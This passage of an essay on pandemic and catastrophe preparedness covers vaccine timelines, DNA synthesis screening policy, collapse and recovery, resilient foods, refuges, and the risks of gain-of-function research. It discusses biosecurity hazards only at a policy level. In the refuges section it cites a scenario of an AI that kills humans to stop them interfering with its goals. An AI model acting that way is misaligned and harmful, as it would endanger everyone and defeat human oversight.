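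The number of lives the vaccines saved is less certain, though even the lowest estimate is a very large benefit. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated 14.4 million in one year based on officially reported deaths, and 19.8 million based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) assumed that infection was less deadly and estimated about 2.5 million over a longer period.

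Drugs helped as well. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It suppresses inflammation rather than attacking the virus, so doctors could use it without waiting for a drug designed for COVID-19.

Eleven months was still too slow for many people. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate vaccine coverage. Governments and vaccine funders have since adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a threat. That would be a great achievement, but if cases doubled every three days, as in Snyder-Beattie's example, 100 days would allow 33 doublings, enough to turn a single case into 8.6 billion, more than the world's population. This is only a rough illustration,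 because real outbreaks slow down as they run out of people to infect, but it shows why vaccines against the fastest pandemics need other defences to buy time.

### Why barriers that work against any pathogen appeal

Unlike a filter, a vaccine usually has to match its target. Snyder-Beattie thinks that developing countermeasures for a ranked list of pathogens makes sense against natural threats but fails against a determined adversary, who can choose something that is not on the list. Most such lists would have left out mirror bacteria. Barriers and detection can still help because even an unusual pathogen must physically enter the body to do harm and must spread widely to cause a catastrophe.

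Kevin Esvelt, who works on evolutionary engineering at MIT, made a sharper version of the argument in September 2026. He thinks vaccines would reliably fail against an adversary who could use AI to design many virus variants that escape immunity. Defenders would have to deal with every variant that worked, even if most didn't. Esvelt says the necessary design tools don't exist yet, though he thinks some researchers are trying to build them.

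His argument is a persuasive reason not to rely on vaccines alone, but a weaker reason to neglect them. Researchers may develop vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses, and most recorded pandemics were not designed. For a natural outbreak, a vaccine that takes a year is probably still more useful than a stockpile of masks that people may not wear. Whether additional money should go to vaccines or barriers therefore depends on which threat one is worried about. A longtermist mainly concerned about extinction has more reason to favour barriers, even though there is less evidence for them than for vaccines.

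### Did prepared countries do better against COVID-19?

In 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. Both then had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries with lower scores.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) examined 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Higher trust in government and in other people, and less corruption, were associated with fewer infections. If the association is causal, raising trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40% of infections. Whether it is causal is very uncertain, because high-trust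 countries differ from others in many ways.

Other researchers have defended the index. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma et al., 2023) adjusted for the age of each population and for unreported deaths, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. Both factors make rich countries look worse in the raw figures, because they have older populations and record deaths more completely.

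So the scores may have contained some information, but a government could not have relied on them to forecast its own performance. This weakens the claim that preparedness is well understood. It is only indirect evidence about respirators or clean air, since the index mostly measured institutions and plans. How well a filter captures particles is much easier to predict than how a country will use its filters.

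### What pandemics cost and what preparation returns

Even so, the potential savings are so large that a measure can be worth funding even if it is quite likely to do less than hoped. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022) uses the frequency and severity of pandemics since 1600 to estimate an expected loss of more than $700 billion a year from future pandemics, counting deaths, lost output and damage to education. This is a long-run average, and most of the loss would fall in a few very bad years.

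They then considered a programme costing $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards. It would keep enough vaccine factories and supplies ready to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months of a new virus appearing. They estimated a net gain in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

A simpler calculation shows why the result doesn't depend on fine details. Spreading the initial $60 billion over 20 years and ignoring interest puts the programme's cost at $8 billion a year. It would pay for itself by reducing a $700 billion expected loss by a little over 1%. The investment would still look good if the estimate of losses were several times too high.

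These figures support preparedness as ordinary public policy, but they provide little evidence about the far future. They come mainly from the history of natural disease, from which humanity has always recovered. They also concern vaccine capacity, so we can't assume the same rate of return for far-UVC lamps or improvised clean rooms.

### Policy and funding in late 2026

Governments have made progress on screening DNA orders, but it remains incomplete. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that takes full effect in October 2027. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify their customers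 and report suspicious orders. Recipients that violate the policy can lose their federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future administration could revise it.

Congress could close that gap. In January, Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, which would make the Commerce Department require screening by gene-synthesis suppliers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee. Support is unusually broad, with signatories to the open letter in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google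 DeepMind and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative is already aiming for a combined law early in the next Congress.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, even without a treaty, because they want to keep access to the American market. IFP has spoken to one German supplier that did something similar because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

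International cooperation has moved more slowly. WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries cannot sign and ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits, as Africa Global Village reports in *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. They disagree about what countries should get in return for sharing. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries might then hand over data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines that companies make from it. In *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), WHO said on 13 November that members still hoped to present the annex to the World Health Assembly in May 2027, a year later than planned.

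The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (2025) estimated in *Financing Global Health 2025* that international health aid fell by 21% in a single year, to about $39 billion, mainly because the United States cut its contribution by two-thirds. In August 2025 the US health department also began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the technology used in the fastest-developed COVID-19 vaccines.

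However, the number of people working on a particular defence is a better guide to neglect than total spending, because most health aid goes to existing diseases. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on securing DNA synthesis. It found nobody working full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. Cotra's claim that biosecurity is neglected looks right, at least for this part of preparedness.

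## Could a disaster end civilisation for good, and what would resilience change?

If a disaster were much worse than any past pandemic, its death toll would matter less to a longtermist than whether humanity would recover. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* summarises the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be a far greater tragedy than the deaths of even 99% of people. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate of 10^14 future lives, a disaster that killed 4 billion people but was followed by a full recovery would mean the loss of only 0.004% as many lives as extinction.

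A disaster can also cause permanent loss without killing everyone, if civilisation collapses and never recovers. By collapse, A Happier World means that society loses the ability to make most industrial technology. The probability of such a loss is the product of three others:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(collapse given catastrophe) × P(no recovery given collapse)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a global catastrophe this century, a 20% chance that it causes collapse, and a 10% chance that humanity never recovers from the collapse. The chance of permanent collapse is then 10% × 20% × 10% = 0.2%, and halving any factor would halve it to 0.1%. A plan for feeding survivors that halved the chance of collapse would reduce this risk as much as preventing half of all catastrophes, although it would not save the people a catastrophe killed immediately. The calculation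 excludes disasters that kill everyone directly, so their probability must be added.

On the same estimate of future lives, a 0.2% chance of permanent loss means an expected loss of 200 billion lives, compared with 400 million from a 10% chance of 4 billion immediate deaths. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such calculations often ignore background risk, the chance that something else ends humanity later. If humanity avoided this loss but then faced a 10% chance of extinction in every later century, it would last about ten more centuries on average. At 10 billion lives per century, that would be 100 billion future lives. A 0.2% chance of losing them would mean an expected loss of 200 million, half the expected immediate deaths. The permanent loss outweighs the immediate deaths only for someone who expects the risk of extinction to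 fall to a low level and stay there.

### Could a disease kill everyone?

In the discussion under Ajeya Cotra's post, Thorstad wrote that he had great difficulty getting people to say which biological catastrophe they had in mind, and that the answers he got were not very plausible. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, he disputes Toby Ord's argument that as biotechnology becomes cheaper, the number of people who could misuse it may grow thousands or millions of times, making it more likely that one of them wants to kill everybody. Thorstad objects that experts find little empirical support for such claims about amateur biology. One reply is that Ord is talking about the whole of this century, and what amateurs could do in 2023 is a poor guide to what they could do in 2085. That is true, but it only makes the danger hard to rule out and gives no reason to put the chance at 3% instead of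 0.03%.

Snyder-Beattie answered Thorstad with the example of mirror life, which he would consider an existential risk if humanity were unprepared. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) that, to cause extinction, a disease carried by people would have to reach even those in shelters, on submarines and in isolated communities. This is the main obstacle to extinction by disease, and the mirror bacteria described earlier might avoid it by spreading without human carriers.

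In December 2024 a group of scientists, some of whom had worked towards building mirror cells, set out these dangers in the journal *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Later discussion has mostly been about how well such organisms would survive outside a laboratory and where to limit research, since mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce on their own and may make useful drugs.

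Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, so estimates of its danger are inferred from ordinary biology. The example provides the specific mechanism Thorstad asked for, but not evidence that it would work on a global scale. People can avoid the danger by not building the organism, so prevention takes unusually few resources.

Even if Thorstad is right that no disease could plausibly kill everyone, a pandemic could still cause permanent loss if it brought down civilisation and the survivors never rebuilt it.

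### What happens after a collapse

The longest record of recovery comes from archaeology. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) compared population declines in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They used the amount of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough index of population, and counted a downturn whenever the index fell significantly below a region's expected growth. They found 154 downturns with a median length of 98 years. The index fell by more than half in about a third of them, and 29 lasted longer than 500 years. Most downturns (86%) ended with the index still below its earlier level, and a new downturn often began before the population had fully recovered.

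Populations that had more frequent downturns tended to withstand later ones better and recover from them more fully. If experience of disaster made them resilient, this is not very reassuring for today's global civilisation, which has never been through a collapse. Riris and colleagues also left out studies that reported no downturns, and a region could recover partly because people moved in from elsewhere.

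More recent cases have the same limitation. A Happier World notes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and half of Europeans but did little harm to the continent's technological and economic development, and that the population recovered within two centuries. The city of Rome took about 1,400 years to pass its ancient peak population, while Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb. But Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and after a worldwide collapse there would be no undamaged country to send help. No recorded collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's population, so none comes close in scale to the cases that matter most here.

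In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez tried to estimate how likely a collapse would be to cause extinction within about a generation. She considered it exceedingly unlikely if half the population died and infrastructure survived, and very unlikely if 90% died in something like a nuclear war that also brought years of cold. Even if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people, she thought extinction fairly unlikely. Her best guess was that extinction would become more likely than not if the number of survivors fell to between 80,000 and 8,000.

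She is optimistic partly because repopulating the world might take only 100 to 1,000 people, and partly because survivors would live far apart. A drought that destroys one group will usually spare a group on another continent. If n groups each have a 99% chance of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99ⁿ. With 8 million survivors, the result depends on how they are grouped:

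| Groups | People in each | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 800 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 1,000,000 | 92% |

Rodriguez finds the high figures implausible because she does not believe that a group of 100,000 or a million people would have a 99% chance of dying out. The assumption that the groups' fates are independent is more doubtful. If there is a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a decade without harvests anywhere, kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation underestimates the danger to the extent that the groups' fates are linked.

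Survivors might also lack the necessary skills. More than 100 men on Sir John Franklin's expedition died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that 1 to 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers, and that others could learn during a "grace period" in which they lived on leftover goods. Those goods would last billions of people only several months to a year, but might last hundreds of millions a decade. If half the population died, she expects violent competition would reduce the survivors to that number or fewer, so she is optimistic about humanity's survival even though most people would die. She calls the work a first step, and spent only a few hours on several of the questions.

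### Why recovery might fail

Rodriguez's estimates are about survival, and there is much less evidence about rebuilding. *Irrecoverable collapse* questions the common assumption in discussions of existential risk that humanity would eventually rebound even if only 1% survived. People developed farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors could do it again. But the Industrial Revolution began only once, in Britain, and historians still disagree about why.

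Survivors would have some advantages over the first industrialists, including machines to copy and textbooks that explain them. But they would have less coal within easy reach. A Happier World thinks that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without easily accessible coal, and gives this as an extra reason to close coal plants quickly.

The climate might be worse too. Farming societies developed during about 10,000 years of relatively stable weather, and *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) warns that survivors might not have that stability. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* reports an assessment of 16 parts of the climate system in which warming could set off self-perpetuating change. Six are highly likely to reach that point at 1.5–2°C of warming.

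Denkenberger and colleagues add that survivors might permanently lose trust in one another, and that trauma could make later catastrophes, such as worldwide totalitarianism, more likely. A slow recovery would itself be dangerous, because a society without modern technology has fewer defences against an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years. If natural disasters would wipe out a pre-industrial population about once every 300,000 years, a 10,000-year recovery would carry an extinction risk of about 3%. Another man-made disaster could come much sooner. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that two catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone.

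Estimates of the combined danger vary widely. Denkenberger and colleagues' cost-effectiveness model includes an estimate of the share of humanity's long-term potential that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy. One version, which drew partly on a survey of researchers, used a range of 1% to 90%. Another, with inputs from the philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg, used 5% to 10%. The first range is wide enough to include both the view that recovery is nearly certain and the view that it is nearly hopeless, and the second reflects a single expert's judgement.

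Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely but possible. In a comment on A Happier World's script, he wrote that the more important question was which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. The permanence formula does not account for this possibility, because a civilisation that rebuilt its factories under a lasting tyranny would count as recovered.

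### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. They write the probability that a given threat causes extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. The product c × g corresponds to P(catastrophe) in the permanence formula. That formula follows one route through the last layer, in which civilisation first collapses and then fails to recover, and it also counts a collapse that never ends in extinction.

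| Measure | Main layer | What it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Prevention | Someone starting an outbreak |
| Early detection, respirators, clean air | Response | An outbreak becoming a global catastrophe |
| Food production without sunlight | Resilience | Famine causing collapse |
| Plans for losing electricity and industry | Resilience | Failures of food, water and transport causing collapse |
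| Refuges | Resilience | Nobody surviving, or too few people to rebuild |

The categories overlap. For example, respirators for power-station staff also provide resilience if they keep the grid running once a pandemic has spread worldwide.

The three probabilities multiply, so halving any one of them halves the overall risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which one can be halved the most times with the money available. A large asteroid impact would be a global catastrophe from the start, so spending on response would achieve little, and the money would be better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. When every layer has a decent chance of stopping a threat, a large budget should cover all three, because each layer becomes harder to improve as the easy opportunities run out. A small budget may do more good in a single layer.

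This reasoning strengthens the case for resilience against nuclear war. Preventing the war would be better than surviving it, but prevention already receives billions of dollars a year, according to Denkenberger and colleagues, while few people work on feeding the survivors. Someone who gives more weight to people alive now has a stronger reason to favour prevention, because resilience cannot save those whom the war kills directly. The model does not show how to divide money between threats such as pandemics and AI, and it ignores how work on one layer can help or hinder another.

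### Food without sunlight

A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could burn many cities and send up enough smoke to block much of the sunlight for five to ten years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that the resulting famine could kill more than 5 billion people. They also estimated that a war between India and Pakistan, which have far smaller arsenals, could lead to more than 2 billion deaths. Both estimates assume that international food trade stops.

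The toll could be so high because the world stores only about half a year's food. If nothing grew for five years, those stocks could feed about a tenth of people for the whole period. This matches an estimate, cited by Denkenberger and colleagues, that about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would die. To keep everyone alive, other sources would have to supply the remaining 90% of the food.

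Storing enough food in advance would be very expensive and slow, and buying it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished today. Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, and his colleagues instead propose resilient foods, which need less sunlight or none. These include mushrooms, sugar made from wood fibre, protein from bacteria that live on natural gas or hydrogen, and seaweed, which grows in cold, dim water. Simple greenhouses could also protect crops in the tropics. Denkenberger and colleagues report that these foods could supply several times the calories everyone needs.

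That figure describes what is technically possible, but increasing production fast enough is the harder problem. Stored food would last six months, or a year if surviving farms and fisheries met half of people's needs. New production would have to grow enormously in that time, which is the main reason to write plans and run pilot projects beforehand. The proposal also assumes that most factories and infrastructure outside the target areas still work.

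People would also have to be able to afford the food. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that even a 10% fall in world food production could raise prices beyond what the poor can pay, and cite an estimate of 500 million deaths. This could happen even though people could make up the shortfall by wasting less food and using fewer crops for animal feed and fuel. Resilient foods would increase the supply, but governments would still have to keep trading and help people who could not afford to eat.

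Resilient foods would benefit the long-term future mainly by preventing collapse. Rodriguez expects humanity to survive a nuclear winter even without them, because the models she consulted show much milder cooling in the Southern Hemisphere, where some farming could probably continue in Australia and New Zealand. If she is right, their value to a longtermist depends on how likely mass famine is to cause a permanent collapse.

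### Losing electricity and industry

Extreme solar storms, cyberattacks and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could all disable electricity over large areas. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how a pandemic might do the same more slowly. In this scenario, illness and fear keep utility workers at home, so small faults go unrepaired. Electricity supply and demand fall out of balance, power stations shut down automatically, and too few staff remain to restart them. Water, telephones and fuel production then fail, and hungry people leave the cities. A stockpile of respirators could stop this sequence at several points by letting essential staff keep working.

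Protecting the grid is the obvious precaution, but it is expensive. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, and that doing so worldwide would cost around $100 billion. Protection against cyberattacks would cost more. They therefore propose much cheaper backup plans for living without industry until people can restore it.

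Farmers without synthetic fertiliser could grow more beans and other crops that add nitrogen to the soil, and could use wood ash for other nutrients. Denkenberger and colleagues expect yields of about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare per year, and say this could feed everyone. At that yield, the world's 1.5 billion or so hectares of cropland would produce nearly 2 billion tonnes a year. Eight billion people eating half a kilogram of dry food a day need about 1.5 billion tonnes a year. These figures support the claim, but they leave a surplus of only about a third to cover waste, seed and working animals.

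Much of the food would also be far from the people who need it. The plan includes moving city dwellers to the countryside to help with harvests, fitting ships with sails and using animals to pull vehicles. A network of shortwave radios with protected backup power would let authorities tell people that a plan exists and coordinate the response. The network may be the most valuable part, because a workable plan is useless if people panic before they hear of it. In 2021 probably only thousands of people knew about such measures, and many of them were untested.

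A large nuclear war could take away both sunlight and industry. Most of the proposed sunless foods depend on industry, and most of the plans for coping without industry depend on sunlight. Some options would remain, such as extracting calories from leaves without machinery. But the evidence that either plan could feed nearly everyone does not show that this would be possible in a war that made both plans necessary.

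### Refuges

Refuges are meant for disasters in which the other defences have failed. The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. Permanent occupation matters because a disease with a long incubation period could infect people before anyone knew to go inside. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Nick Beckstead has argued that new refuges would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

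Under Rodriguez's model, adding a refuge that has a 50% chance of surviving, independently of every other group, halves the chance of extinction however many other groups exist. For Beckstead to be right, the refuge must be likely to fail in the same situations as everyone else, or the chance of extinction must already be so small that halving it achieves little. A refuge would be most useful if it had protections that existing isolated groups lack, such as filtered air or several years of stored food.

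Whole islands could preserve a working society, with engineers, hospitals and universities, rather than just a small group of survivors. Nick King and Aled Jones shortlisted New Zealand, Iceland, the United Kingdom, Australia and Ireland as places that might remain complex societies after a global collapse, and judged New Zealand the most promising (the abstract of their analysis appears in the online notes *Resilience*). An island that kept its industry could greatly speed recovery elsewhere. But New Zealand imports its refined fuel, so its geography would help less if it had not planned for the loss of trade.

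Neither kind of refuge would be reliable against an enemy determined to leave no survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an agency risk and give the example of an AI that kills humans to stop them interfering with its goals. Such an enemy could anticipate where people would hide and look for them there. A refuge that protects people well against a pandemic may therefore protect them much less against the AI catastrophes that many longtermists fear most.

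## Can preparedness make things worse?

It is hard to say how often preparedness backfires in general, because it includes measures as different as stockpiling masks and studying deadly viruses in laboratories. Research meant to prepare for a pandemic could start one, warnings could give someone the idea for a weapon, defensive programmes could alarm rival states, and protection could make people careless. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others, and some affect a wider range of measures.

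### Research that could start an outbreak

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reported making versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the researchers were looking for genetic markers that health officials could watch for in wild viruses. Such experiments became known as gain-of-function research, although biologists also use that term for a lot of harmless work.

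After a public outcry, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In 2014, leading American government laboratories reported a series of safety lapses, which Epstein describes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). Staff had shipped live anthrax that they should have inactivated, found smallpox vials that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier, and accidentally contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these lapses involved an enhanced virus, but they happened in laboratories that should have had some of the best precautions in the country. That October, the government paused funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017.

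*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) estimates the risk that such experiments accidentally start an outbreak. American laboratories at the second-highest level of containment have about two staff infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, so ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18% chance of at least one. Based on models the paper cites, an accidental flu infection has a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 1% to 11% chance that the ten laboratories would cause an outbreak in that time.

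The benefits could still outweigh that risk. There have been four natural flu pandemics since 1918, or about 0.4 per decade. If every laboratory outbreak became a pandemic as bad as a natural one, the programme would have to reduce the harm from natural flu pandemics by about 2% to 27% to break even. The lower figure seems possible. Fouchier has argued that his laboratory's extra precautions made the true risk many orders of magnitude smaller than such estimates suggest. But a pandemic descended from H5N1 could be far worse than a typical one.

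The case therefore depends on how much the research helps, and the critics are more convincing on this point. Lipsitch and Galvani note that most H5N1 sequences from birds were over eight months old when they appeared in the main public database, too late for a list of dangerous markers to give much warning. The effect of a mutation also depends on the rest of the virus, so a marker found in one strain may mean little in another. They recommend safer methods, such as studying single viral proteins, and developing vaccines that each protect against many flu strains. *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (Adam, Magee and colleagues, 2017) concluded that the promised benefits had yet to appear.

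Defenders of gain-of-function research have some concrete examples. Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues, many of them from laboratories that advise WHO on flu, described in *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (2014) how data from such studies had helped them choose viruses for vaccine development. A group called Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, added that research often has unexpected results, so nobody can weigh its risks and benefits accurately in advance. That is fair, but the group thereby also admitted that it is uncertain whether the work does more good than harm.

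Research probably caused one pandemic, the H1N1 flu that appeared in 1977 and circulated until 2009. The virus was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, which is hard to explain unless someone had kept it in a freezer. Lipsitch and Galvani attribute the pandemic to a laboratory accident. Other researchers suspect a vaccine trial that went wrong, which would make it an even clearer case of preparedness causing harm. Whether research played any part in the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed.

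Staff can also cause harm deliberately. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter.

### The American ban of 2026

The United States has now largely stopped paying for this research. On 5 May 2025, a day before a milder policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, sets out the detailed rules. It prohibits federal funding for work on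 a biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and is likely to have one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or evade vaccines. An independent panel must review borderline projects. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and extending it to do so would require a new law.

Wain-Hobson, who has criticised gain-of-function experiments for more than a decade, welcomed the US ban on dangerous ones and thinks it covers work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, worries that the wording could prove too lax or too strict (the Chinese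 news site Huxiu, *Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial*, 2026). About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay on hold until the agency has its own rules.

The tuberculosis projects show that a safety rule can also do harm by stopping useful medical research. This harm is much smaller than that of a pandemic, and better guidance could reduce it.

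### Collecting wild viruses

Another approach to preparedness is to look for dangerous viruses in animals before they infect people. From 2009 to 2020 the US Agency for International Development spent about $200 million on PREDICT, a programme that sampled bats, rodents, primates and people in some 30 countries and found roughly a thousand previously unknown viruses. In 2021 the agency announced a $125 million successor, DEEP VZN. It ended DEEP VZN early, in 2023, after biosecurity experts and officials objected.

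People who collect animal viruses could infect themselves in the field or the laboratory, although nobody has shown that this ever started a pandemic. Kevin Esvelt worries more about what happens after collection. He argues that if researchers test which viruses could spread among people and publish the results, they give a list of candidate weapons to anyone who can assemble a virus from its genetic sequence. The expected benefit is also doubtful. In a 2018 comment in *Nature*, Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued that surveys of animal viruses would not predict the next pandemic, because there are so many viruses and so few spread among people. They preferred to monitor people where infections are likely to cross over from animals.

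Supporters reply that PREDICT trained thousands of people and strengthened laboratories in countries where outbreaks often begin. That is probably its best-established benefit, but a government could fund both without the virus hunting. Lipsitch and Galvani opposed creating new pandemic viruses but did not ask for extra scrutiny of work that isolates and describes natural ones. However, they wrote in 2014, when making a virus from its sequence was harder and more expensive. The main risk now seems to come from ranking viruses by how dangerous they would be to people. Collecting samples is less worrying, provided that laboratories handle them safely. NIH (2026) has proposed extending its laboratory-safety rules, which currently cover genetically modified material, to unmodified agents that cause human disease.

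### Warnings and secrets

An information hazard is true information that could cause harm if it spread. The al-Qaeda weapons programme mentioned earlier is the best-known example in biosecurity. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A ban can also draw attention to a weapon. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who founded Japan's biological weapons programme, reportedly reasoned that germ warfare must be effective if the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited it.

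Al-Qaeda never carried out a known biological attack, whereas Ishii's programme killed thousands of people. We can't tell what would have happened in either case without the warning or the treaty. Ishii might well have found another argument for his plans, and the Geneva Protocol may have discouraged other countries. These cases show that publicity can interest dangerous people in biological weapons, but they are little evidence of how often it does.

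The flu experiments raised the same problem in a more technical form. In late 2011 an American advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. Epstein reports that after reviewing revised papers in March 2012, the board voted unanimously to publish one in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. Since experts can disagree this much about the same paper, a funder can't expect a simple rule about what is safe to publish. Under the 2026 policy, information hazards are among the harms that might make research too dangerous to fund. But the policy prohibits purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, only when a country, institution or person on a list of concern is involved.

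Secrecy has its own drawbacks. It is partly why David Thorstad struggled to find out which biological catastrophes people feared. Senior people in effective altruism, including some who worked on biosecurity, told him that the details were too hazardous to share, and rejected his suggestion that they ask a government health agency or the CIA to evaluate them independently. They may have had good reasons, but a donor in Thorstad's position can't judge whether a secret argument is strong or weak. Secrecy also makes it harder to argue for harmless measures such as respirators. Someone who asks a government for billions of dollars' worth of them has to explain why ordinary pandemic planning is not enough, and may not want to publish the most persuasive explanation.

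Mirror life is an encouraging example of how to warn people about a biological danger. Scientists described the danger publicly while the organisms were still far from possible, and less than two years later American policy prohibited federal funding for creating them. Openness worked well because even a determined amateur could not act on the warning, and the people who needed to hear it were the few scientists capable of doing the work. It is harder to warn about something that many people could already make. In that case, it is sensible to describe the type of danger and the defences against it publicly, and to let independent reviewers see the details in private.

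### Suspicion between states

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme and restricted research to defence. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, in 1972. It then secretly expanded its programme, largely through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

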